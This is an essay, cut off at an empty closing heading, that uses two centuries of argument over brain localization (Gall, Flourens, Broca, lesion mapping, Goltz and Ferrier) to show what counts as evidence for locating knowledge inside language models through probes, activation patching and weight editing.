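# Brain localization and AI interpretability: what a century of argument shows about locating knowledge and goals in models

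## What localization means in a brain and in a language model

Localization of function is the claim that a mental function or a piece of knowledge depends more on one restricted part of a system than on the rest. The opposing view, holism, is that a function depends on the brain, or a large part of it, acting as a whole. Scientists have argued over the two since the early nineteenth century. In recent years, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, have begun to make localization claims too. They propose that a fact, a skill or a goal sits in certain components of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Like neuroscientists, they remove parts, stimulate parts, and read signals from parts while the model runs. Many of the errors in the brain dispute were about what counts as evidence, and a person studying a model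 can make most of them again.

### Gall's organs of the mind

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) was a German physician who began lecturing on the brain at his house in Vienna in 1796. Philosophers of the time divided the mind into general powers such as perception, judgement and memory. Gall thought these powers useless for explaining why one person excels at music and fails at arithmetic, and he wanted faculties that differ between people and between species. *Cerebral localization of higher functions* (Engelhardt, 2019) quotes a letter of 1798 in which Gall reasoned that distinct and independent faculties ought to have their seats in distinct and independent parts of the brain. His final list had 27 faculties, from the reproductive instinct and love of offspring to wit and religion. He placed the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain, and the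 other 26 in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the two hemispheres.

Gall used the skull to find these organs in living people. Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, traces the idea to Gall's boyhood, when he noticed that schoolmates who learned easily by heart had large, prominent eyes. In the mature doctrine, a striking talent implies a strong faculty, a strong faculty implies a large organ in the cortex, and a large organ pushes out the skull above it. Followers called this phrenology, a word Gall never used. Each step needed its own evidence, but Gall mostly compared talents with head shapes. He had worked out his main principles by 1798, and his assistant Johann Spurzheim recalled that in 1800 Gall had not yet begun to examine the structure of the brain.

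*Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) recounts how Gall argued that the cerebellum was the seat of the sexual drive. He estimated its size from the thickness of the neck and the distance between the bony knobs behind the ears, then collected cases: stallions have thicker necks than geldings, a widow with convulsions and strong desires had a hot and swollen nape, and a bust of the painter Raphael, who supposedly died of his sexual appetites, bulged at the back. When anatomists objected that the human cerebellum is fully developed by the age of two, long before any sexual drive, Gall replied that his own observations differed. Once, entering a hospital for the first time, he heard a woman shouting obscenities and offered to renounce all his opinions if her skull were not remarkably large at the back. A listener at his lectures reported that it was. The prediction could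 have failed, but Gall chose the case, and nobody counted the obscene patients with ordinary skulls.

Eling and Finger credit Gall with drawing on many kinds of evidence, from comparative anatomy to disease. But he trusted skulls most and dismissed evidence that contradicted them. Young writes in *The Functions of the Brain* that Gall "sought confirmations and failed to take exceptions seriously enough". Young also finds Gall's explanations circular. Explaining a mother's love by a large organ of "love of offspring" only renames the behaviour, much as Molière's physician explained opium's effect by its power to induce sleep.

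### Flourens removes the tissue

Pierre Flourens, a young physiologist in Paris, studied the brain more directly. In experiments reported to the Academy of Sciences in 1822, he cut away parts of the brains of hens, pigeons, rabbits and other animals and watched what they could still do. This method is called ablation, the deliberate removal or silencing of a part. A lesion is any damage to a part of a brain, whether from disease or experiment. Eling and Finger point out that Flourens did not set out to test Gall, though historians have often written as if he had.

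When Flourens removed the cerebellum layer by layer, the animals staggered as if drunk but seemed otherwise normal, so he concluded that it coordinates movement. Damage to a small region of the brainstem stopped breathing and killed the animal almost at once. *Phrenology Examined*, his polemic from the 1840s, reports that he could take a considerable slice from the front, back, top or side of the cerebral hemispheres without destroying an animal's intelligence. As he cut further, intelligence gradually weakened and then vanished, and when one sensation or faculty disappeared, they all did. He concluded that the hemispheres work "by their whole mass" and that the understanding is a single thing. Flourens was still a localizer about the brain as a whole, assigning movement, sight, breathing and intelligence to separate organs, and was a holist only about the hemispheres.

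Gall answered with several objections, some of them fair. A surgeon cannot remove one part without disturbing its neighbours, or make exactly the same cut twice. An animal that is bleeding to death cannot show whether it has kept its sexual instinct. A pigeon's brain is a poor guide to a human one. Gall also had Spurzheim repeat the operations, and reported that rabbits still ran and fed themselves after losing much of both hemispheres.

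Young makes the more damaging point that Flourens sliced through the cortex without regard to where the supposed organs lay. Such cuts damage many organs at once, so every function would have declined together even if Gall's map had been right. Flourens also watched for perception, judgement and will in general, so a hen that had lost one special ability but could still see and walk would have passed as intact. He had a philosophical stake in the answer as well, since he dedicated his book to Descartes, who held that the mind was indivisible.

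Gall was right that the cortex contains specialised parts, although he put nearly all of them in the wrong place, and right that what those parts do has to be discovered by observation. He also did more than anyone to establish that the brain is the organ of the mind, a merit that even Flourens called "by no means slender". W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, a textbook account, credits this mainly to his demonstration that animals with larger brains tend to behave in more complex and flexible ways. Flourens was right about the cerebellum, and right that experimenters should interfere with a part to learn what it does. He wrongly concluded that the cortex is uniform because his method was too coarse to detect its specialised parts.

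### A modern test of the skull

*An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) was the first test of phrenology with modern instruments. It used MRI scans of 5,724 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to measure the curvature of each scalp at 40,962 points. The participants' questionnaires and tests provided rough matches for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. Lifetime number of sexual partners stood in for the reproductive instinct, and beef consumption for the instinct to kill and eat meat. The study dropped twelve of the 23 because of low numbers, and most of these depended on occupations, such as poet or judge, that few participants had. None of the remaining faculties had a statistically significant relation to the shape of the scalp at any point.

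Parker Jones and colleagues chose the matches partly as a joke, and a determined phrenologist could reject them. Their second comparison, between scalp curvature and the folding of the brain underneath, does not depend on the matches. They found almost no relation, so the last step of Gall's argument, from the shape of the brain to the shape of the head, fails. Flourens had made the same objection from anatomy, and Gall himself had conceded that the outer surface of the skull does not always run parallel to the inner one. The study shows that Gall was measuring the wrong object, but it is not evidence against localization in the brain, because the researchers did not compare the faculties with the brain's own shape.

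### The dispute after Gall

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made dogs' limbs move by passing current into the cortex. Localizers and their opponents argued at a medical congress in London in 1881. In 1906 the neurologist Pierre Marie attacked Broca's claim; according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, he thought Broca had studied both the brain and the patient inadequately. Karl Lashley revived holism in 1929 with experiments on rats in mazes. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a man who could no longer form lasting memories after a surgeon had removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes. Functional brain scanning spread in the 1990s and produced many maps of healthy people's brains. The argument now extends to language models, in which researchers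 can record or alter every component.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a capable model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

To get there, the model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every list. A typical layer has working parts of two kinds. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head operating at "of" can bring over what the model has computed at "Tower". The feed-forward layer (confusingly, a layer within the layer) then transforms the list at each token separately. If *h* is the list at one token, the feed-forward layer in its simplest form replaces it with

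*h* + *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*h*)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are large grids of numbers and *f* is a simple function that sets negative values to zero or close to it. The entries of *f*(*W*₁*h*) are what researchers call the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

The numbers in the grids are weights. Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed while people use the model. The lists and the neuron values are activity, which the model computes anew for each text. Whatever a model has learned about Paris must be stored in its weights, because only they remain from one text to the next. But that knowledge affects an answer only through activity. In a brain, the nearest counterpart to weights is the strength of the connections between nerve cells, and the nearest counterpart to activity is the firing of those cells. The comparison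 is loose, because a brain's connections keep changing with use.

Researchers often look for a direction instead of a single neuron. The activity *h* is a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow *v* in that space. The product *h*·*v*, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the activity extends along the arrow. If French landmarks score high on some *v* and Italian landmarks score low, *v* is a candidate for "is in France". Every neuron may contribute a little to *v*, so a property can correspond to a single direction even when it is spread across many neurons.

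### Three senses of localization

Suppose a researcher reports that a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is localized in a few middle feed-forward layers. This could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

Representational localization means that information can be read from a small part of the system. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. To test whether a landmark's city can be read from certain layers, the researcher trains the probe on the activity that many landmarks produce there, then tests it on other landmarks. Training and testing on a single landmark would not work, because a probe that always output "Paris" could score perfectly. If the probe succeeds on the new landmarks, the city is readable in those layers. To show that it is more readable there than elsewhere,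 the researcher has to try the same kind of probe on other parts of equal size.

Causal localization means that changing the part's activity changes behaviour. To test this, the researcher might run the model on a sentence about the Colosseum, copy the activity of the chosen layers, and paste it into the run about the Eiffel Tower. If the output moves from "Paris" to "Rome", the layers affect the answer. The result supports localization if the same swap elsewhere has much less effect and the model still produces normal text on other subjects.

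Knowledge is localized in a part of a model, in the editable sense, if changing that part's weights changes the knowledge. The researcher alters only the weights of the chosen layers until the model completes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome". A real change of knowledge should carry over to other wordings and to questions that depend on the fact, such as which country a visitor to the tower needs to reach. It should not change unrelated facts, such as the Louvre being in Paris. Only experiments can show whether the best place to edit a fact is the place that causal tests identify.

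Flourens's work provides an example of localization in the representational sense but not the causal one. After he removed an animal's hemispheres, images still formed on its retinas and its pupils still responded to light, yet the animal no longer saw. An observer could have read the scene off the retina, but the image no longer guided the animal's behavior. Gall hoped to read a trait from a place, so his skull readings would have been representational evidence if they had worked. Flourens's ablations were causal evidence. Neither man could rewrite the connections behind a single memory and leave the others alone, as the editable sense requires.

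All three senses also depend on the size of the part. A probe with access to the whole model can read anything that is readable, so a claim of localization means little until the researcher states how small the part is. The same is true of brains, since Flourens localized intelligence to the cerebral hemispheres but thought it was spread throughout them.

### Necessary and sufficient

Causal evidence can show that a part is necessary for a function or sufficient for it. A part is necessary if the function fails without it, and sufficient if acting on that part alone produces the function. In the running example, a researcher tests necessity by silencing the chosen layers and checking whether the model still completes the sentence with "Paris". To test sufficiency, the researcher scrambles the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activity in the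 chosen layers alone. If "Paris" returns, that activity was sufficient, given the rest of the model to process it.

A part can be necessary for a function without being where that function is located. In his Vienna lectures, Gall placed an organ of "vital force" in the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brainstem, reasoning that cutting it was the quickest way to kill an animal. By 1806, in Amsterdam, he was arguing that such deaths don't prove there is a special organ, because the medulla is a connection and cutting it separates parts that are themselves intact. Eling and Finger draw this account from the notes of Martinus Stuart, a minister who attended the lectures. Similarly, if removing a layer ruins every answer a model gives, about Paris or anything else, that layer may only connect parts that still work.

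A test of necessity can also miss a part that contributes. If either of two parts can supply the answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will find neither necessary. Flourens found that the losses from small ablations were often temporary. This recovery is equally consistent with a cortex in which every region does the same work and with a cortex of specialised regions, some of which can take over from others.

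## Evidence from patients with brain damage

Patients with brain damage provide causal evidence about abilities that pigeons lack, above all speech. But physicians can't choose where the damage occurs, as Flourens could when he cut into pigeons' brains. They have to wait for a stroke, a tumour or a wound, and before brain scanners they usually had to wait for the patient to die to see where the damage was. They also tend to report the patients who interest them.

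### Broca's two patients

In the spring of 1861 the Anthropological Society of Paris was debating whether speech was located in the frontal lobes, the front part of the two hemispheres. Gall had proposed that it was, and the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had used a long series of autopsies to support the idea independently of phrenology. On 4 April Bouillaud's pupil Ernest Auburtin said that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever found intact frontal lobes in a person who had lost speech but kept the rest of their intelligence. Opponents cited people with deep frontal damage who had talked until their last day. According to Broca's paper of that year, Auburtin answered that such damage might have missed the part needed for speech, and that only a person who could still speak after the complete destruction of both frontal lobes would count against him. He thus accepted that people with frontal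 damage can often still speak, but held that loss of speech always means frontal damage.

A few days later Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital, found a dying man named Leborgne on his ward. For twenty-one years Leborgne had said almost nothing but "tan", usually twice in a row and with expressive gestures. Broca called the condition aphemia, in which the patient understands, thinks, and moves the tongue and lips freely but cannot articulate words. He distinguished the ability to articulate words from the general faculty of language, the ability to connect an idea with any kind of sign, because he thought poor analysis of the functions was the greatest obstacle to localizing them. He also wrote that speech was not localized if damage to any convolution (a fold of the cortex) could abolish it, but that if the damage consistently occupied one convolution, that convolution was almost certainly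 the seat of speech.

At autopsy, Broca found a lesion on the surface of the left frontal lobe. He preserved the brain in alcohol for a Paris museum instead of dissecting it, but he could see that the damage reached the insula, a patch of cortex hidden beneath the folds at the side of the brain, and the corpus striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement. He used the patient's history to single out one convolution. Leborgne had lost his speech about ten years before his right arm began to fail, and Broca argued that the disease had started in the third frontal convolution, where it had destroyed the most tissue, and had reached the deeper parts later. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the most damaged area was the first to be damaged.

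That autumn he examined Lelong, an 84-year-old who had had a stroke the year before and had since been able to say only five words, including "oui", "non" and "toujours". Broca wrote that the lesion occupied "exactly the same seat as with the first", and concluded that the third frontal convolution, and perhaps the second, seemed indispensable for articulate speech. He based this claim of necessity on two brains, neither of which he had cut open. Within four years he had seen enough other cases to notice that nearly all the lesions were on the left.

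Other physicians kept collecting cases for and against localization. In 1878 the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard told audiences in Chicago that the cells that move an arm are scattered throughout the brain, and he cited patients whose lesions had caused no symptoms or different ones from those localization predicted. Jewell, in *On Dr. Brown-Séquard and His Recent Lectures*, answered with animal experiments and an Italian collection of 97 cases supporting localization, and predicted that in five years no informed physician would doubt it. Jewell may well have been right that the 97 cases were better studied. But neither collection could show how often a given lesion causes a given symptom, because nobody knew how many similar cases had gone unpublished.

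### Marie's attack and the debates of 1908

In 1906, Pierre Marie denied that the left third frontal convolution had any special role in language. He had seen right-handed patients who still spoke after losing it, and others who had Broca's symptoms although it was intact. He also reinterpreted Broca's original cases. He said that Leborgne's lesion extended back towards the region of the temporal lobe that Carl Wernicke had tied to understanding speech in 1874, and that Lelong was a demented old man with a shrunken brain and no real frontal lesion. Marie held that there was only one aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), caused by damage in and around Wernicke's region. He argued that Broca had described this aphasia combined with a failure of articulation, which Marie attributed to damage in a deep zone around the insula and the basal ganglia, clusters of cells under the cortex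 that help to control movement.

The Neurological Society of Paris devoted three sessions to the dispute in the summer of 1908, with Jules Dejerine defending Broca. The anatomist Augusta Dejerine-Klumpke raised the strongest objection, that the front of Marie's deep zone contains fibres running to and from the third frontal convolution. A lesion there could disconnect the convolution without damaging it, so Marie's patients with an "intact" convolution were poor counterexamples to Broca's claim. Gall had made a similar point about the medulla. The sessions ended without agreement.

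### Scanning the preserved brains

Broca had left the brains whole, so Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues could examine both with high-resolution MRI in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). In Leborgne, the disease had destroyed the entire insula, much of the basal ganglia, and parts of the temporal and parietal lobes further back. It had also destroyed the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres that joins the frontal lobe to those regions. In places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right. The worst surface damage was in the middle third of the inferior frontal gyrus, the modern name for the third frontal convolution. Textbooks now place "Broca's area" towards the back of that gyrus.

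Lelong's brain had shrunk severely, which fits with his eight years in hospital for dementia before the stroke. But the stroke had also left a distinct lesion in the back part of what is now Broca's area and smaller lesions in the superior longitudinal fasciculus. It had spared the front part of Broca's area. The insula had shrunk but had no lesion.

So the two lesions were not in exactly the same place, and both patients had damage to a major connecting bundle that Broca could not have seen. Marie was right about the extent of Leborgne's lesion and about Lelong's atrophy, but wrong to deny that Lelong had a frontal lesion. Forkel (2022), in *Lesion symptom mapping*, notes that researchers have repeatedly reinterpreted famous cases as their instruments changed. Early scans mapped damage to the cortex, later ones found damage beneath it, and the most recent studies map severed connections.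 Leborgne's and Lelong's cases are compatible with all of these readings because each man had damage to several parts of the brain.

### Jackson's distinction and distant effects

In 1874 the London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson wrote that locating the damage that destroys speech is a different thing from locating speech. Even a perfect map of the damage would not show what the missing tissue used to do, because the physician observes only how the rest of the brain behaves without it. Jackson emphasised that speechless patients can often still swear, as Auburtin had noticed in one of his patients, who ended every reply with the same oath. If a person can utter a word in anger but not on request, the lesion has removed one way of producing it, and some other part of the brain can still produce it. Star (1983), in *Scientific theories as going concerns*, quotes Jackson's complaint that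 both camps attacked him although he was "neither a universaliser nor a localiser".

Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, described another reason why damage in one place can disrupt a function carried out elsewhere. Healthy tissue can stop working when a distant lesion deprives it of its usual input, an effect he called diaschisis. A stroke in one cerebral hemisphere often lowers blood flow and energy use in the opposite, undamaged half of the cerebellum. In the early twentieth century, von Monakow used diaschisis to explain why many patients improve in the weeks after a stroke, proposing that the distant regions start working again. This adds a third explanation for the temporary losses that Flourens saw, and it does not require one part of the brain to take over from another. It also means that symptoms in the first days can lead observers to overestimate what the destroyed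 tissue did.

### The insula and the direction of an inference

In a modern version of Broca's argument, researchers study many patients and look for the place where their lesions overlap. In 1996 Nina Dronkers published such a study of apraxia of speech, a disorder in planning the movements needed to speak. All 25 stroke patients with the disorder had damage to the same small part of the left insula, which was intact in the 19 stroke patients without the disorder.

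To see how an overlap can mislead, take an imaginary hospital with 500 stroke patients. Strokes favour the insula, because it lies in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, the vessel that most strokes block, so suppose that 400 of the 500 have insula damage. A speech disorder affects 100 patients and has nothing to do with the insula. By chance alone, about 80 of these 100 will have insula damage. A researcher who overlays their scans will report that 80 percent of the lesions overlap in the insula. But of the 400 patients with insula damage, only 80 have the disorder, or 20 percent, and of the 100 with an intact insula, 20 have it, also 20 percent. Damage to the insula makes no difference. If *D* is the deficit and *L* the lesion, the two probabilities are related by

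*P*(*D* | *L*) = *P*(*L* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) / *P*(*L*) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.2

The overlap method estimates *P*(*L* | *D*), the chance of the lesion given the deficit. To show that damage to the insula destroys speech planning, researchers need *P*(*D* | *L*), the chance of the deficit given the lesion. Auburtin had made a claim about the first probability but exempted himself from making one about the second.

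Dronkers had guarded against the simplest form of this mistake. In the imaginary hospital, 80 percent of the patients without the disorder would also have insula damage, so a comparison group would expose the coincidence. But Dronkers's comparison group had only 19 people. If 15 percent of all stroke patients without apraxia of speech had insula damage, a random 19 of them would still include nobody with that damage about one time in twenty. At that rate, if one stroke patient in ten had the disorder, fewer than half of those with insula damage would have it, even if every patient with the disorder had insula damage.

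Argye Hillis and colleagues reversed the test in 2004 by selecting patients according to their lesions, 40 with insula damage and 40 without, and examining them within about a day of the stroke. Apraxia of speech was no more common in those with insula damage. It was associated instead with damage or poor blood flow in the back of the left inferior frontal gyrus (Broca's area). Hillis and colleagues explained the earlier finding by arguing that lasting speech disorders tend to follow large strokes, which usually damage the insula. Lelong, who had almost no speech and no insula lesion, fits their account better, although Lelong's brain had atrophied and is therefore weak evidence either way.

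The two studies also differ in timing. Dronkers tested people long after their strokes, when some of those with smaller lesions would have recovered. Karnath (2020) argues that a study should not mix recent and old strokes, and that researchers studying how the healthy brain is organised should do both the scan and the behavioural test early. Early testing avoids the effects of recovery, but diaschisis is strongest then. Hillis and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring blood flow, which can reveal tissue that is alive but not working, though not every region that has merely lost its input.

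### Damage to Broca's area alone

Timing also matters for Broca's claim. In the 1970s Jay Mohr found that people with strokes confined to Broca's area often fell silent, then recovered most of their speech within weeks or months. The lasting syndrome called Broca's aphasia followed much larger lesions, and Dronkers and colleagues list later studies that agree.

In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome after stroke* (2021), Andrea Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues studied 134 stroke survivors and separated the effect of damage to Broca's area from that of damage next to it. Lasting difficulty with speech was associated with damage to the white matter (bundles of connecting fibres) near the area, and damage to the area itself did not add to the difficulty.

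A person can therefore lose Broca's area and, given time, speak again, so the area is not indispensable in the sense Broca intended. The early loss of speech suggests that the area may still contribute to speech in a healthy brain, even if other regions can compensate after damage. Researchers who call a part necessary need to state how long after the damage they tested.

### Damage that follows the blood vessels

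Strokes damage neighbouring regions together, which biases lesion studies even when researchers choose patients by lesion and test a comparison group. Suppose a function needs both region A and region C, but not region B, which lies between them. Of 1,000 patients, 100 lose A and B to a stroke, 100 lose B and C, and 20 lose B alone. The 200 patients who lost A or C have the deficit. Damage to B correlates with the deficit at 0.94, while damage to A and damage to C each correlate with it at only 0.67, so a researcher who tests one region at a time will wrongly place the function in B.

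Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues showed in 2014 that real strokes produce errors of this kind. They assembled scans of 581 people with recent strokes, the largest such set at the time, and simulated deficits that depended on damage to places they had chosen. The standard analysis, which tests each point of the brain separately, consistently put the critical area in the wrong place, and the displacement followed the branching of the arteries. Studying a new group of patients will usually not reveal the error, because blood vessels have much the same layout in everyone, so strokes at a second hospital will also implicate B. Mah and colleagues also showed that methods that analyse the whole pattern of damage at once can do better, given data from enough patients.

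Another remedy is to study lesions with a different cause. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) analyses 252 people who had surgery for slow-growing brain tumours. Their lesions do not follow the arteries as stroke lesions do. But a surgeon who removes cortex also cuts fibres beneath it, and the difficulty of separating the effects of the two is one of the study's starting problems. Dejerine-Klumpke had raised the same difficulty in 1908.

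### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in different places sometimes cause the same symptom. Scientific American's *Neuroscience Discovers Power of "Lesion Network Mapping"* describes a study of 29 people who developed the slowness, stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease after a stroke or another sudden lesion. Most of the lesions lay outside the substantia nigra, the small region that degenerates in ordinary Parkinson's disease. The researchers suspected that the lesions had damaged different parts of a single network, though Flourens might have taken the same finding as support for holism.

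Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, is a way of looking for such networks. The researcher first marks each patient's lesion on a standard brain. The researcher then uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, rather than data on the patients' own connections, to map which other regions have activity that rises and falls with activity at the marked spot. These connection maps are averaged across patients, and the regions that appear in most of them form the symptom's supposed network.

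In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method produces much the same map whatever lesions are put into it. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, van den Heuvel, a neuroimaging researcher in Amsterdam, had noticed that the published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, and then like those for migraine, insomnia and vertigo.

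The reason is simple algebra. Let *C* be a table in which each row lists how strongly one brain region is connected to all the others in the healthy group, and let *M* be a table that marks which regions each patient's lesion hit. Then

map = sum over all patients of (*M* × *C*)

Multiplying by *M* selects rows of *C*, which the procedure then adds together. If 1,000 patients each had a lesion in a different one of 1,000 regions, it would add up every row, and the result would be the total connectivity of each region, whatever illness the patients had. With only 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the map already correlated with total connectivity at more than 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of 102 published maps, 78 correlated significantly with total connectivity, and for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder the correlation was 0.97. When the researchers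 scrambled *C*, the maps changed to reflect the scrambled table.

Developers of the method replied that they already knew of the overlap and corrected for it. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their data with a test that compares one condition's lesions with lesions from other conditions, and found maps specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel answered that no extra test can help while every map comes from the same table. Fox admitted that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis. The dispute affects more than 200 papers and at least seven clinical trials, some of which stimulate the brain at sites the maps suggest.

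The most useful reply so far is a null model, which runs the same analysis on an input known to lack what researchers are looking for. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and overlap. They then kept only the regions that the real lesions implicated more strongly than the moved ones. Regions remained in the maps for visual deficits, stuttering and amnesia. The amnesia map included the hippocampus, part of the tissue that Scoville and Milner's patient had lost. No regions remained for migraine, for 100 lesions from a mixture of conditions, or for 100 artificial lesions.

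This refutes the strongest version of the criticism, that the method cannot detect anything specific. But when Van den Heuvel and colleagues ran their own null model on 78 published maps, 70 failed. A map can also pass because the lesions were clustered. If most patients with visual deficits have damage in or near the visual system, a map of the visual system adds little to what the lesions already showed. Even a map that passes shows only correlations. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that a physician cannot use such a map to determine which part of the network causes the symptom, or whether to excite or suppress that part, and proposes using the maps to choose what to test in animals.

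### Selected patients and selected prompts

Researchers have recently begun using lesion studies to evaluate language models. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) treat maps from stroke patients as ground truth for judging the aphasia-like errors of a damaged model. All of the patients had strokes in the left hemisphere, so the maps include any bias that comes from how the arteries determine where strokes cause damage. The researchers acknowledge that similar errors do not imply a similar mechanism.

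A more common risk lies in the choice of prompts, the texts a researcher gives the model. A researcher can silence any combination of a model's components, without being limited to the patterns of damage that arteries produce in the brain, but still has to choose which cases to study. Suppose someone writes 50 sentences about the locations of landmarks, keeps the 30 that the model completes correctly, and finds that one attention head is highly active in 28 of them. This is the overlap method again, and the head may be just as active in 28 out of any 30 sentences. To find out, the researcher has to take a large random sample of text, pick the passages in which the head is most active, and count how many concern the location of a landmark. The 20 discarded sentences matter too, because if the head was equally active in those, its activity does not distinguish success from failure.

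Features of a prompt can occur together, just as brain regions supplied by the same artery are often damaged together. If every prompt has the form "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then a landmark, the task of locating it and the words "city of" always appear together. An attention head that responds only to "city of" will look exactly like one that retrieves locations, and testing more prompts of the same form won't distinguish them. Researchers could tell them apart by testing prompts that require a landmark's location but don't use the word "city", and prompts such as "She moved to the city of", which mention no landmark.

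## Evidence from animals with parts of the brain removed

Operating on animals avoids two problems of studying stroke patients. The experimenter can choose where the damage falls, whereas in a stroke it depends on the arteries, and can give the same animal the same test before and after the operation. But the experimenter still has to remove the intended tissue and little else, and has to pick a test that would reveal any lost ability. Most disputes over animal lesions have concerned one of these two requirements.

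### The London congress of 1881

In August 1881, physiologists at the International Medical Congress in London debated localization in the cortex. The two main speakers, Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier, brought animals. Goltz, professor of physiology at Strasbourg, had been removing large parts of dogs' brains for six years. He accepted that regions of the cortex differ, but denied that the cortex contains small, separate centres. Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist working in London, had mapped such centres by stimulating and destroying small areas of monkeys' brains.

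Goltz spoke first, opening a suitcase on the lectern to show a dog's skull with only a tiny portion of brain left in it, according to Atlas Obscura's *How 19th-Century Zombie Dogs Revealed the Workings of the Brain*. He had removed brain tissue at first with a jet of water and later with rotating drills. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an 1882 reprint of the Lancet's report, gives his main claim that a dog could lose most of the grey matter (the tissue that contains the nerve cells) of both hemispheres, including every area that Ferrier called motor or sensory, and live for a long time without definite paralysis. It could still see, hear, smell and feel, though dully, and it moved clumsily and behaved as if demented. Goltz also complained that the localizers disagreed about where the centres were and could not explain why animals recovered. He said their theories,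 like an apple, could "look very tempting and still have a worm inside", as translated in *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000).

Ferrier did not dispute Goltz's observations, but replied that structures beneath the cortex might be enough to produce the behaviour he saw in a dog, that nobody should generalise from one species, and that Goltz's methods could not make a lesion with definite limits. Ferrier and his colleague Gerald Yeo burned away chosen areas with an electrically heated wire. They dressed the wounds with antiseptics, so most of their monkeys escaped infection and the two men could observe the animals for months.

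The audience then went to a laboratory at King's College to see the animals. Visitors could feel large gaps in the skull of Goltz's dog, but apart from some clumsiness it seemed almost normal. The Lancet's reporter did not think it looked demented. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, mention that the dog, oddly, showed no fear when someone cracked a whip and ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face.

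Ferrier's first monkey had lost the motor area of its left hemisphere in January. Its right arm was powerless and bent at the elbow, and it could barely use its right leg. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot exclaimed "C'est un malade!" (it's a patient). In the second monkey, Ferrier and Yeo had destroyed the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe on both sides six weeks earlier. When somebody exploded a percussion cap beside it, it did not startle, but the paralysed monkey did. The paralysed monkey could still hear despite a large hole in its cortex, and the deaf one climbed about normally, so neither loss was a general effect of brain damage.

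Goltz and Ferrier agreed to let others check the lesions. The dog and the paralysed monkey were killed under deep anaesthesia, and a committee of anatomists and physiologists examined their brains. Ferrier's lesion was where he had predicted. Goltz had left considerable parts of the dog's cortex in place, including parts of the areas Ferrier considered motor. Ferrier and Yeo's *A Record of Experiments on the Effects of Lesion of Different Regions* reprints the committee's full description of the monkey's brain, which shows that the lesion was less exact than it first seemed. The damage spread into the parietal lobe behind the motor area and spared almost a third of the main motor fold.

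### Why the dog failed as a counterexample

Gamboa argues in *Goltz against cerebral localization* that Goltz made large, irregular lesions on purpose, although historians have often blamed his defeat on crude surgery. Goltz reasoned that losing an ability after an operation proves little, because the cause may be a side effect on tissue elsewhere, whereas keeping it shows that the missing part was not indispensable. A single such case would therefore refute the theory of localization. He accepted a loss as evidence for localization only if it was permanent and appeared in every animal with the lesion. He had learned to be careful after reporting in 1876 that dogs with damage to both hemispheres could never again hold things with their front paws, a claim he withdrew three years later after watching other dogs for longer.

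This reasoning is sound if the part is really gone, but the committee found that it was not. A dog that can still move with some of its motor cortex left does not contradict Ferrier. His own result was also hard to dismiss under Goltz's rule as a passing side effect, because the monkey's arm had stayed useless for months and the nerve fibres running from the damaged area to the spinal cord had degenerated.

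Goltz also argued that if the cortex contained separate centres, different dogs should have lost different abilities, because his water jet never removed quite the same tissue twice. Instead, the 51 dogs in one series all ended up much alike. But he had drilled in about the same region of the skull each time, and lesions that large would have overlapped heavily.

Ferrier therefore won the argument about these two animals. But the dog's remaining cortex did not explain why dogs and monkeys differed so much. Goltz switched to knives and began to do autopsies, and in 1892 he described dogs whose hemispheres he had removed completely. One lived for 18 months. He reported that these dogs still showed the abilities that the localizers had assigned to centres in the cortex, and leftover tissue could no longer explain the result.

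### Species and recovery

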